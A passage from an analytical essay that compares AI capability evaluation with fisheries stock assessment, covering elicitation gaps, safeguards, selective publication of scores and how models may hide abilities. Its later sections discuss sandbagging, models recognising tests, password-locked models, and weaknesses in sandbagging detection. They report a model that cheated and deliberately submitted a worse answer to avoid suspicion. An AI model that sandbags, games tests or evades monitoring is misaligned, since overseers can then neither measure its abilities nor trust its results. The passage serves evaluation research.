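| SWE-bench Pro: fix real software | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified: operate a computer | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: work at a command line | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| Firefox 147 | 88.4% | not reported | 8.8% |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 score almost the same on tests where the classifiers are rarely triggered. On Terminal-Bench, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safeguard, and Opus 4.8 finished them. If the other attempts went as well as Mythos 5's, the interrupted ones scored about 70%, below Opus 4.8's own average. The interrupted tasks may have been harder, changing models halfway may have hurt, or the difference may be due to chance.

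In hacking tests, the safeguards hide nearly all of Fable 5's ability. They flagged 407 of its 410 attempts at ExploitBench, after 27 turns on average. Anthropic publishes no hacking scores for Fable 5 because they are almost identical to Opus 4.8's. An outsider who inferred the hacking ability of Fable 5's weights from its public behaviour would therefore be badly wrong. In fisheries terms, this is a problem of availability, as with fish in a marine reserve that boats may not enter.

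Refusals are easier to correct for than a domed selectivity curve, because the apps show users which model answered. A tester can then treat the result as missing instead of as a failure. Anthropic's first safeguard against using Fable 5 to build rival language models would have been harder to correct for, because it altered the model's capabilities while the model ran. An outside tester could easily have mistaken a low score on such work for real weakness. Anthropic soon replaced this safeguard with a handover to an Opus model, and updated the system card two days after publishing it.

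When a developer tightens its safeguards between two releases, the newer model can seem to have lost an ability. Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards for Fable 5.1 as for Fable 5, so testers can compare the two models' biology results more reliably. Those results still cover only what the public can reach. Anthropic ran its own hacking tests on Mythos 5 with the safeguards off, because someone who stole the weights or got around the classifiers would have the model's full ability.

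### One low score, several explanations

Suppose that general benchmarks put a model at 150 on the ECI. A hazard test, which measures one dangerous skill, has a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.1. The model's expected score on the test is 1 / (1 + exp[0.1 × 5]), or 38%, but it gets only 10%. A score of 10% corresponds to a capability of 155 − ln(9)/0.1, or 133, which is 17 points below the estimate from general benchmarks.

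The model may really be weak in this field. Alternatively, it may be just as strong as elsewhere, with an elicitation gap of 17 points because the testers used poor prompts or tools. The score depends only on the model's ability in the field minus the gap, so any combination that comes to 133 fits equally well:

| Ability in the field | Elicitation gap | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 133 | 0 | 10% |
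| 142 | 9 | 10% |
| 150 | 17 | 10% |

If refusals count as failures, a fully capable model that refused nearly three-quarters of the questions would also score about 10%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the result, because with a *σ* of 0.1, scores around 38% have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, and the model scored 28 points below 38%.

Taking the low score at face value is like assuming that the gear has a flat-topped curve, which is cautious when managing a fishery but not when testing for a dangerous ability. But an evaluator who always assumed that the missing points were hidden would put the model at 150 regardless of its score on the hazard test, which would make the test pointless.

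Other tests in the same field can help. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes an index for hacking alone, based on about fifteen benchmarks, that puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. If such an index also put the model in the example at 133, real weakness would be more likely, unless the tests shared a flaw. A classifier that blocked all fifteen would lower every score, just as old cod that had left the Gulf of Maine would be missing from every survey there.

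The more direct approach is to improve the elicitation and test again. If the score rises to 38%, the testers have found the 17 points. If it stays at 10%, the model is more likely to be really weak, but how much more likely depends on how good the elicitation was.

### When elicitation sets a bound

Barnett and Thiergart deny that evaluations can set an upper bound on capability. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that whether they can depends on assumptions that a developer can partly check. For misuse by people, testers only have to draw out more capability than the attackers could, and a hundred full-time contractors probably have more skill and time together than all the terrorists who work alone. But better tools can outdate the bound, so the developer has to keep control of the weights and repeat the test as methods improve.

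The argument is harder to make when a model may have abilities that only unusual circumstances bring out. Testers can prompt a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to comply with every request. This overcomes a general reluctance to do harm, because the reluctance also appears during training, where the developer can remove it. It works less well if the model underperforms only on the few tasks that matter, as a sandbagging model might.

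Testers can instead fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the dangerous task or on similar ones. For the result to bound the model's ability, three things must be true:

- The model underperforms on the training tasks too, not only on the tasks in the test.
- The training penalises underperformance, so the people who grade the work or write the examples must recognise or produce work as good as the model's best.
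- The training removes the underperformance instead of leaving some of it in place.

If ten dangerous tasks are split into five for training and five for testing, a model could hold back on a single test task and the training would never correct it. Training a model to imitate people can also make it worse. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts, so a model trained to copy the humans might lose a strategy that suits it. A model that learns on the job over a month may also gain abilities that no practical amount of training would bring out in advance.

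Fine-tuning can also err in the other direction, by teaching an ability that the model didn't have. Redwood Research suggests that developers could probably train even GPT-2, a model from 2019, to behave harmfully whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt. If fine-tuning raised the score in the example from 10% to 38%, the result would show that someone with the weights could reach 38%, but not that ordinary users could get the same from the original model. Training on tasks that differ from the test reduces this problem, but makes some underperformance more likely to remain.

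Redwood Research recommends checking elicitation methods on models with a known hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues introduced such a check with "password-locked" models. They train a model to do a task badly unless the prompt contains a password. Testers then try to restore its performance without the password and compare the result with its performance when given the password. Fisheries scientists release tagged fish for a similar purpose.

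Tagged fish don't always behave like other fish, and a model that researchers trained to underperform may likewise be easier to unlock than one that underperforms for other reasons. Redwood Research thinks that testing a few varied locks would do much to settle whether this is so. A limitation that is harder to overcome is that researchers can lock only an ability that someone has already elicited. If no known method elicits an ability, a password test can't show how much of it remains hidden.

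### What better elicitation has added

Anthropic's June 2026 system card shows how much several kinds of elicitation raised Mythos 5's scores. For comparison with the 17-point gap, the last column of the table gives each gain in index points, assuming a slope of 0.1 for every test. The table also includes GPT-4 Turbo's earlier gain on the memory-flaw benchmark.

| What changed | Test | Score | Index points |
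|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and code tools | Humanity's Last Exam | 59.0% to 64.5% | 2 |
| Tools | CharXiv, reading scientific charts | 88.9% to 93.5% | 6 |
| Several agents instead of one | BrowseComp, finding obscure facts online | 88.0% to 93.3% | 6 |
| Up to five working sessions instead of one | ProgramBench, rebuilding programs | 84% to 93% | 9 |
| Better supporting software for GPT-4 Turbo | Memory flaws | 5% to 71% | 38 |

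None of the gains for Mythos 5 would close a 17-point gap, but the gain for GPT-4 Turbo is more than twice that size. The smaller gains come from a developer that was already testing its model carefully. Telling Mythos 5 to keep trying when it stopped early on ExploitBench raised its average only from 10.44 to 10.75 of the 16 steps.

Some gains are similar from one model to the next. On Humanity's Last Exam, tools added 8.1 percentage points for Opus 4.8 and 7.9 for Mythos Preview, so an evaluator might have expected about 8 for Mythos 5. The actual gain was 5.5. Among other developers' models, tools added 10.8 points for GPT-5.5 and 7.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An allowance based on older models would have worked reasonably well here. But web search is a familiar kind of help, and the allowance matters most for methods that nobody has invented yet.

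Anthropic's Mythos 5 at first did worse than Mythos Preview on two tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. After Anthropic used a program to improve the prompts, or fine-tuned Mythos 5 on its own successful attempts, Mythos 5 came close to the level Mythos Preview had reached without such help. At least part of the apparent weakness was an elicitation gap, unless the fine-tuning taught new skills. Mythos Preview might also have improved with the same treatment.

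Small differences in scores may reflect only how a test was run. On Terminal-Bench, the benchmark's maintainer measured GPT-5.5 at 81%, and Anthropic measured it at 83% with the same supporting software and level of reasoning effort. The choice of software also matters. Anthropic replaced its previous package partly because the old one ran out of time 2.7 times as often as the new one.

### Getting more out of the same questions

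Rewording a question is an easy form of elicitation. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword each question from six benchmarks in several ways, and kept only the versions with the same meaning. They measured the share of versions that each AI model answered correctly, which they call accessibility. For the typical model, whether the answer was right depended on the wording for 55% of questions on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and for 20–24% of questions on two mathematics benchmarks and one tool-use benchmark.

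If a model succeeds on a question with a share *A* of its possible wordings, the chance that at least one of *k* random wordings works is 1 − (1 − *A*)ᵏ. When *A* is 20%, the model will probably fail a single test, but a user who tries five wordings has a 67% chance of success. An attacker usually needs only one success, so the ordinary score understates the danger.

In a smaller experiment, Faghih and colleagues compared five attempts at one wording with one attempt at each of five wordings. Varying the wording raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance that all five attempts succeeded. Fisheries scientists likewise learn more from five hauls in different places than from five in the same place. The experiment used only four models, all much weaker than today's best, so the gain for current models could be larger or smaller. Rewording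 also leaves the tools and the task unchanged, so it can reveal only part of an elicitation gap.

When a benchmark has become too easy, the way a model reaches its answers can still indicate how capable it is. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this on 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026. It used only questions that the three best earlier models had all answered correctly, and only the new models' correct answers, so that scores could not distinguish the models. A language model then compared the full records of two models' work at a time and judged which model was more capable. The paper used these judgements to predict how the new models would do on harder questions.

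The average squared error was 0.26, about a fifth of the error from assuming that each new model was as good as the average earlier one. Simpler signals, such as answer length, did not do significantly better than that assumption. Much of the information was in the models' written reasoning. Without it, the error on hacking questions rose from 0.20 to 0.75. This limits outsiders, because developers of closed models often withhold the reasoning.

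The method was less reliable for earlier periods. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat the simple assumption in four of the ten periods the researchers tried. It also underestimated the first reasoning models, which arrived in early 2025, because judges that had learned from older models were comparing a new way of working with an old one.

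## Results that are missing, withheld or deliberately lowered

Even a test of the right difficulty for an ability doesn't help outsiders if the developer never publishes the score. Accidental gaps in the data make an estimate less precise but don't bias it. Gaps bias the estimate when results are missing because of what they were, as when a crew throws back small fish or a developer leaves out an embarrassing score. A model that fails a test on purpose causes much the same problem, except that the score is present but too low.

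### Gaps that depend on the missing value

Analysts often see only a selected or censored version of the full data, as Cui points out in *The Statistical Compass* (2026), and the reason the rest is missing matters. The pandemic cancelled the 2020 pollock survey, so that gap is unrelated to the number of pollock. If a laboratory tests only models from American companies, the gaps depend on the company's country, which the analyst can see and adjust for. Data are "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after the analyst has adjusted for everything on record.

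Suppose that all the scores on a benchmark follow a distribution *f*(*y*), and that a score of *y* has a chance *r*(*y*) of being published. The published scores then follow a different distribution:

*g*(*y*) = *f*(*y*) × *r*(*y*) / *R*

where *R* is the share of all scores that reach the public. If *r* is the same for every score, it cancels out and the published scores are a fair sample. If high scores are more likely to appear, an analysis that ignores *r* puts the average too high, and adding more published scores only narrows the interval around the wrong answer.

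The remedy is to model the scores and the reporting together. Let *f*(*y*) be the probability density of a score *y*, and *r*(*y*) the probability that a score of *y* is published. Each published score then contributes *f*(*y*) × *r*(*y*) to the likelihood. Each result known to be missing contributes the average of 1 − *r*(*y*) over the scores it might have had, weighted by *f*(*y*).

The published scores rarely determine *r*. Suppose the full set of scores is a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the chance of publication doubles with every ten points, from 5% at a score of 50 to 10% at 60. The published scores then also form a bell curve, with the same standard deviation and an average of about 57, so their shape doesn't show that results are missing. The same curve would appear if the true average were 43 and the chance quadrupled with every ten points,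 or if the true average were 57 and developers left out results at random. Knowing how many results are missing usually doesn't identify the right explanation, because each one can match that number with a different overall rate of publication. The analyst needs an assumption about *r* or evidence from outside the published scores.

### The best of several runs

Suppose a model would average 60% on a benchmark over many runs, with a standard deviation of four points between runs. Its developer runs the benchmark five times and publishes the highest score, which will be 64.7% on average. If *F*(*y*) is the share of runs that score below *y*, the best of *N* runs follows the distribution

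*N* × *f*(*y*) × *F*(*y*)ᴺ⁻¹

so a reader who knows *N* can correct for the selection. For a reader who doesn't, a published score of 65% could mean any of these:

| Runs | Average gain from picking the best | Implied true average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 65% |
| 2 | 2.3 | 62.7% |
| 5 | 4.7 | 60.3% |
| 20 | 7.5 | 57.5% |

When a test measures a dangerous ability, publishing the best run is the safer error, because an attacker can also try several times. But a developer that wants its model to look harmless has a reason to publish the lowest run, and the lowest of five runs averages 55.3%. Readers therefore need to know which run the developer picked and how many it had to choose from.

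### Fish that never reach the landing records

Crews throw back fish that are too small to sell or that they have no quota to land. Many of these fish die without appearing in the landing records. If crews discard the same share of each age group every year, a catch-at-age model can treat the missing young fish as part of the fleet's selectivity, but it still leaves out the discard deaths. If crews suddenly discard more young fish, perhaps because a large cohort has just become big enough to catch, the model's estimates can make that cohort look ordinary in size.

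Some landings go unreported, and crews have the most reason to hide them when quotas are tight. The cohort of 1,000 fish produced catches of 236, 143 and 87. If crews report half of every catch, the analyst still gets the right mortality rates but estimates a starting cohort of 500. If reporting falls from 100% to 75% to 50%, the recorded catches are 236, 107 and 44. These fall much faster than the real catches, so an analyst who assumes constant fishing mortality estimates it at 0.65 instead of 0.30, and the starting cohort at about 540.

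### How catch rates misled the northern cod assessments

Catch rates are also a selective sample, since skippers avoid places where they expect few fish. As a stock shrinks, boats can keep finding its remaining dense schools. Fisheries scientists often describe this with a power:

catch rate = *q* × *N*ᵇ

If *b* is 1, the catch rate is proportional to the stock. If *b* is 0.3, the stock has to fall by 90% before the catch rate halves.

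Research tows off Newfoundland fit this pattern. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* groups the tows by how much cod they caught. Between 1981 and 1992, the share that caught less than 100 kg rose from 76% to 97%, while the share that caught 100 to 500 kg fell from 22% to 2%. Tows that caught more than 500 kg stayed at about 1.5% until 1992, after which there were none. A skipper who could find those dense patches of cod would have noticed little change until the patches disappeared.

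The cod catch peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, with foreign fleets taking most of it. Canada extended its control to 200 nautical miles in 1977, and the commercial catch rate more than tripled between 1978 and 1985. According to Baird, Bishop and Murphy's *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, the research survey always implied a smaller stock than the catch rates did. The government's scientists usually chose an estimate midway between the two, although they had no justification for any particular weighting. They later concluded that part of the rise in catch rates had come from more efficient boats.

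In 1987 the two sources seemed to agree better, because the 1986 survey had found far more cod than earlier ones. The analysts suspected that the low survey readings from 1984 and 1985 were wrong, because the water had been unusually cold in those years and the surveys had also found fewer flatfish, which boats hardly fished. They estimated the stock at about 1.5 million tonnes of cod aged four and over. Baird and colleagues give two figures for the 1988 catch that this implied at the target fishing rate, 266,000 tonnes and about 290,000 tonnes.

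By early 1989, newer data left little doubt that the high 1986 survey was the outlier. A later assessment put the 1986 stock at about 60% of the earlier estimate. The target fishing rate now implied a catch of 125,000 tonnes for 1989, less than half the previous limit. The actual limit was 235,000 tonnes, which scientists expected to leave the stock at about the same size, but the fishery closed three years later.

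Catch rates may not fully explain the cod collapse. Shelton questioned the standard lesson, and some assessment scientists concluded that more cod had begun to die of natural causes. Their conclusion depended on assuming that survey errors for different ages were independent. Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, built a statistical model to test whether natural mortality had increased. The dispute is hard to settle with catch and survey data because an unreported catch looks the same as a natural death.

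### Treating the reported catch as a lower bound

Later models of northern cod allow for more than a small error in the reported catch. Cadigan (2016), in *Updates to a Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) State-Space Integrated Assessment Model*, uses reported landings only as a lower bound on the true catch. The model allows the true catch to be up to 1.5 times the reported landings for 1983–92, and up to twice the reported landings for 1993–2014. Within those bounds, it finds the catch that best fits the surveys, the ages of the fish and the returns of tagged fish. It estimated that reported landings were about 85% of the true catch in 2010–14.

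Cadigan calls the bounds subjective and perhaps unrealistic, because recent landings figures leave out recreational fishing and are certainly too low. When he raised the bounds to between 1.5 and three times the reported landings, the estimated stock size changed noticeably but the mortality rates changed much less. Similarly, in the cohort example, steady under-reporting halved the estimated cohort but did not change its mortality rates.

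Statisticians call a value censored when they know only that it lies above or below some limit. Cadigan's paper gives the formula for a survey that covers only part of the stock. If the survey finds *X* tonnes with lognormal error *σ*, and the model's spawning stock is *B*, the contribution to the likelihood is

1 − Φ([ln *X* − ln *B*] / *σ*)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. He tried it with an invented survey of 500,000 tonnes and an error of 15%. On those figures, a *B* of one million tonnes adds almost nothing to the negative log-likelihood, 400,000 tonnes adds 2.7, and 250,000 tonnes adds 13. The formula therefore penalises only stocks that are too small. It didn't force the answer, however. The invented survey raised the estimate for 2014, but the upper end of the model's interval was still only 276,000 tonnes, because the other data pointed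 to a smaller stock.

Researchers can use tags to measure the reporting rate itself. They ask anyone who catches a tagged fish to send in the tag, and offer a high reward for some tags, assuming that nearly everyone will claim it. Comparing the two return rates shows how often people report an ordinary tag. For northern cod, this reporting rate fell from 84% in 1997 to 65% in 2014. If 65 tags come back at the 2014 rate, people caught about 100 tagged fish, but an analyst using the 1997 rate would estimate only 77.

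Cadigan had no such measurements for tags released before 1997, so he could use the number returned to estimate how quickly the tagged fish disappeared, but not how heavily boats were fishing. Even with the later rates, people had returned fewer tags since 2007 than the better-fitting version of his model predicted. Reporting may have fallen further, or the model may have overestimated fishing. The official assessment still corrects for incomplete records of fish removed, according to *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025), from Canada's fisheries department (DFO).

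In AI evaluation, the equivalent of a high-reward tag would be a test whose result someone has promised in advance to publish. An independent laboratory could pick a random sample of the tests that developers run, repeat them, and publish every score. Comparing these scores with the ones developers publish would show which scores they tend to leave out. This would work only for tests that outsiders can run, which excludes many of the most dangerous tests.

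### Private tests on a public leaderboard

The best-documented case of selective publication in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. Singh, Nan and colleagues examined two million of these contests, involving 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025 in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). They found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories.

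To see how much luck could add, they submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points for each score, so the 17-point gap could easily be chance. With that error, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points above the true value on average.

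In practice, versions differ in quality, so picking the highest scorer selects for quality as well as luck. Suppose the true scores of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the measurement error is 11 points. The winner would score about 46 points above the average version, of which about 35 are real and 11 are luck. If the company then releases that version, only the 11 points are a bias. But Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the public could use the version on the leaderboard. They also submitted two different versions of another model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059.

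The paper's estimate of the effect is less clear. Its summary of the simulation puts the gain from ten versions at about 100 points, while the main text puts the gain from 20 versions at about 50. These figures can't both be right for the same simulation, because the best of 20 can't be worse on average than the best of ten. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of Cohere's rivals.

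Models also disappeared from the leaderboard after publication. The site officially listed 47 as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that it had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 to voters. Of those 205, 64% were open models, whose weights anyone can download. The scoring method needs a chain of contests to connect every pair of models, and each removal weakens that chain. The researchers' main recommendation was to make all scores for submitted models permanently public.

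### Dropped tests and unpublished hazards

Some results are missing because models scored too high for the tests to be informative. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic stopped reporting the AI-research tasks that have a maximum score, because they no longer separated recent models. Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, had beaten the best human performance on every task in the set. The tasks had helped rule out dangerous ability, because a model that failed them lacked skills it would probably need. They can't rule it out for models that succeed at all of them.

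A reader who knows this rule can treat a dropped score as a lower bound, much as Cadigan treats reported landings. Ignoring the score also loses little, because scores near the maximum are imprecise. But if a later model gets worse at the task, nobody outside the company will see it. And if a developer drops tests without giving a reason, readers can't tell whether a test became too easy or the model did badly on it.

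Anthropic also excluded individual trials in which its checks found a problem, including cheating. Mythos Preview had found two ways to cheat that the company had not seen before in these tests. Removing fraudulent scores is right, but it can introduce bias. If a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining trials over-represent those that were going well.

Some developers publish nothing about certain hazards. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, checked the public documentation of 14 widely used image and video generators. Only the two documents for OpenAI's Sora models had dedicated sections on child safety and this material. The document for OpenAI's DALL-E 3 covered explicit content in general, while those for Google's Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1 and for several open models covered neither. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no such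 document. The paper cautions that a generator without a document may still have safeguards.

How much a missing result tells us about a model depends on how developers decide what to publish. Suppose that 30% of models would give a worrying result on some hazard test, and that developers publish 80% of reassuring results but only 40% of worrying ones. A model with no published result would then have a 56% chance of giving a worrying one. If developers published 60% of both, the chance would stay at 30%. These figures are invented, and the real ones would be hard to find, because a developer may also publish nothing if it never ran the test or if the details would help an attacker.

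### Estimating what has not yet appeared

The species-counting method that Li and colleagues applied to theorems goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If *n* observations include *n*₁ items that appeared exactly once, the chance that the next observation is something new is about *n*₁/*n*. With 50 such items in 1,000 observations, that chance is about 5%.

Predicting far ahead is harder. For 100 times as many requests, the raw formula's first three weights are 100, −10,000 and one million, which is why it is so unstable. Li and colleagues multiply each weight by a probability:

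weight for items seen *s* times = −(−*t*)ˢ × Pr(at least *s* successes in *k* trials)

where each trial succeeds with probability 1/(*t* + 1). With *t* at 100 and *k* at 6, one of the values they tried, the first three weights are 5.8, −14.3 and 19.0. This makes the estimate much steadier, at the cost of some bias.

The method assumes that all the requests are independent draws from one fixed distribution, so its estimate applies only to one way of asking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named 120 theorems and got an estimated total of 201, while a small Llama model with three billion parameters named 1,035 and got 1,331. The small model is unlikely to know six times as much mathematics. Claude probably kept naming the same famous theorems, so the method measured the variety of its answers more than its knowledge. On human diseases, a Qwen model named 763 and its estimated total was also 763, which implies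 that it had no others left to name.

Evaluators with a representative sample of conversations could estimate the chance that the next one will show a new kind of unexpected ability. If reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and found 12 kinds that appeared only once, that chance would be about 12 in 10,000. But an ability that a model never shows under the sampled conditions adds nothing to this count, so a model that always underperforms when tested would seem to have no abilities left to discover.

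### When a model can recognise a test

A sandbagging model in effect makes the chance of a true result depend on its own capability. Suppose that a model with capability *C* deliberately fails a share *h*(*C*) of the questions on a hazard test and tries its best on the rest. With the logistic curve of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its expected score is

[1 − *h*(*C*)] / (1 + exp[−*α*(*C* − *D*)])

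On a test with a difficulty *D* of 150 and a slope *α* of 0.1, an honest model with a capability of 140 scores 27%. A model with a capability of 170 could score 88%, but if it deliberately fails 69% of the questions, it also scores 27%. If only the most capable models deliberately lower their scores, scores rise with capability up to a point and then fall, and the analyst underestimates the models that matter most.

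One reason *h* might rise with capability is that better models are better at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models do this. They collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which were which. They used a fifth of the records to choose up to five questions that worked well for each model, because questions that suited one model sometimes worked poorly on another.

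Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more likely to be a test than a random record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest, and the newest model in every closed-source family did best. If a model's ratings follow bell curves of equal width for tests and real use, a model that mistakes 5% of real requests for tests would recognise about 26% of tests at a score of 0.76 and 54% at 0.89.

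The results also depended on which model had written the AI side of a conversation. Every model judged records from Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use, so the mix of records could change how models ranked. The researchers partly corrected for this. Their method also relies on honest answers, and a model could hide its ability to spot tests by deliberately answering wrongly.

A model can recognise a test without saying so or acting on it. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 voiced awareness of being tested in about 9% of the records from one alignment evaluation. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat such figures as a minimum, since models that don't write out their reasoning hardly ever mention being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes that evaluators limit each claim to the conditions in which they tested the model. This is honest but leaves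 open how the model behaves in other conditions.

### How well testers can detect sandbagging

Asking a model whether it is sandbagging doesn't work. *Did you lie?* (2026) used 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to test models that had not been trained to do it. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrongly incriminated itself on three questions, and a smaller one did so on six.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a more demanding experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners. One team trained five models. Two were sandbaggers, which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were honest but had odd habits. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which were sandbagging by reading the models' answers, varying the prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified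 only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers.

The second team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single test question with its correct answer restored full performance in both sandbagging models. This exposed the sandbagging model the team had missed, but the team still classified only two of the five models correctly, because training sometimes improved honest models too. Training on other tasks, or against refusals, was ineffective.

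The false accusations matter less for estimating capability than they seem to, because an evaluator needs to know what a model can do, whatever the reason for its low score. In this experiment, training on one example revealed that. Taylor and colleagues advise developers to train on examples from the test itself before trusting a low score. They share the concern that password-locked models may be unusually easy to restore. People trying to fool the testers also made all the models in the contest, which may have made the models harder to detect than ones that learned to underperform by accident.

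In the contest, reading a model's internal activity looked more promising than reading its answers, but it also produced false alarms. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reviews newer research and finds that such detectors still vary from model to model and perform poorly on types of deception they weren't built for.

*Propensities Please* (2026) instructs models to underperform covertly on dangerous-capability tests, then asks them harmless questions twice, once plainly and once with a label falsely presenting them as such a test. It uses only questions that the same model answered correctly in the plain version, so a wrong answer under the label suggests underperformance. But selecting questions this way can make scores fall even without deliberate underperformance. If a model gets each of these questions right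 80% of the time, its score will drop from 100% to about 80% on any second attempt, with or without the label. Asking the questions plainly a second time would show how much of the drop is due to chance.

Developers also look for sandbagging in real tests. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had another Claude model grade 1,000 records from dangerous-capability tests, 597 of them from a helpful-only version of the model. A researcher reviewed the 20 most suspicious records or parts of records and judged one to be possible sandbagging. In that case, the model had found a way to cheat and deliberately submitted an answer worse than its best, apparently to avoid looking suspicious. In four others, it scored lower because it had decided not to cheat.

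Finding one case of sandbagging in 1,000 is reassuring only if the grader detects most cases. If it detects one in five, there were probably about five. Anthropic could measure the grader's detection rate the way fisheries scientists measure tag reporting, by mixing in records of known sandbagging and counting how many the grader flags. The planted cases might still be easier to detect than real ones.

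### Fish that avoid nets and skippers who hide their catch

Some fish dive or swim aside when a survey ship approaches, so the net catches too few of them. Scientists can measure this avoidance with cameras or a second type of gear, because the fish are reacting to noise and movement. Their reaction doesn't depend on whether the catch will be used in an assessment, and it doesn't change once scientists have worked out a correction.

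A sandbagging model resembles a skipper who under-reports the catch. The skipper knows what the record is for, has most to hide when the catch limit is tight, and may behave differently with an observer on board. An analyst can in principle estimate a fixed reporting rule from past data, but if the rule responds to the threshold or the detection method, those data may describe behaviour that has already changed. Letting catchability drift randomly, as state-space models can, doesn't solve this, because the modelled drift is as likely to reveal fish as to hide them.

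Cadigan dealt with misreporting by using bounds and independent evidence instead of modelling the skippers' motives. An evaluator could likewise treat a hazard score as a lower bound on ability. For the model that general benchmarks put at 150 and a hazard test put at 133, the hazard result pulls the estimate down if treated as an ordinary measurement but barely changes it if treated as a lower bound. A low score then provides almost no reassurance unless the evaluator also sets an upper bound, perhaps by adding the largest gain that later elicitation has produced in older models. Those older models presumably weren't failing on purpose, so a model that is could be hiding more. Training it on correct examples would provide some independent evidence, but only for tasks where someone can supply a correct answer.

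## Weighting sources that disagree or repeat each other

A joint fit normally becomes more precise with each source the analyst adds, but the gain is real only if the sources' errors are independent and they measure the same thing. If ten sources share an error, the fitted estimate will contain it too, despite having a narrow interval. When two sources measure different things, the fit can produce a value that matches neither.

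### A thousand fish from twenty hauls

Fish of similar age swim together, so one haul often brings up fish that are alike. Suppose that a survey team ages 1,000 fish, 50 from each of 20 hauls. If every haul contained fish of a single age, one fish per haul would have been enough, and the 1,000 fish would carry the information of 20. The effective sample size is the number of fish, drawn independently from the whole stock, that would give an equally precise result. For *n* fish in groups of *m*, it is

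*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

where *r* is the correlation between fish from the same haul. Statisticians call the denominator the design effect. If *r* is 0.5, the design effect is 25.5 and the 1,000 fish are worth about 39. Ageing twice as many fish from the same hauls would add less than one effective fish, whereas spreading the original 1,000 over 40 hauls would nearly double the figure, to 77.

Real surveys can be even less informative. *Data weighting in statistical fisheries stock assessment models* (Francis 2011) cites an analysis of fish lengths from 26 haddock surveys off New England. The median effective sample size was 21, half the median number of hauls that caught haddock and 2.5% of the median number of fish measured. In Francis's experience, age samples tend to be somewhat more informative.

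Errors in the model's assumptions reduce the value of age data further. If the model holds selectivity constant but the fleet targets older fish one year, the data will show too many fish at all the older ages at once. *Revisiting data weighting in fisheries stock assessment models* (Francis, 2017) separated this error from sampling error in ten data sets from New Zealand, and found that it made up more than half of the total variance in nine of them. For one fishery for hoki, a relative of hake, sampling error alone implied an effective sample size of 937, but the total error implied 20.

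### Keeping age data from overriding the survey

The pollock model has 900 catches at age but only 42 readings from the bottom-trawl survey. If the analyst treats all these numbers as independent, the age data can outweigh the survey by sheer quantity. Francis's 2011 paper gives three rules for preventing this:

- Don't let other data stop the model from fitting the abundance data well.
- Allow for correlations when weighting age or length data.
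- Don't reduce the weight of abundance data because they may be unrepresentative.

He puts abundance data first because abundance is what managers want to know, and age data inform it only through assumptions about natural mortality and selectivity. In an assessment of New Zealand hake, the survey data fitted best with an unfished stock of 42,000 tonnes, and the age data with 80,000. But the age data fitted only about two log-likelihood units worse at the assessment's own estimate of 45,000 tonnes. The age data also conflicted with each other, since one fishery's ages fitted best at the lowest stock size the analysts tried and the other ages at the highest.

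To apply the second rule, the analyst runs the model with a provisional sample size and compares the average age in each year's sample with the model's prediction. If the squared differences are ten times as large as the sample size implies, the analyst divides the sample size by ten and runs the model again. The assessment for southern hake in Chile had assumed a sample size of 150 fish a year for each of four data sets. Methods that ignore correlation gave sample sizes from 115 to 557, while Francis's method gave 10, 15, 25 and 69.

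When reviewers reweighted the data in three versions of a Pacific sardine assessment, the estimated biomass more than tripled in one and fell by 62% and 29% in the others. In *Choosing the observational likelihood in state-space stock assessment models*, Albertsen, Nielsen and Thygesen (2016) fitted 13 error models to each of four European stocks. Allowing for correlation between ages improved the fit. For North Sea cod, the highest estimate of current fishing mortality was twice the lowest, although only the assumptions about error differed.

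### When two sources point in opposite directions

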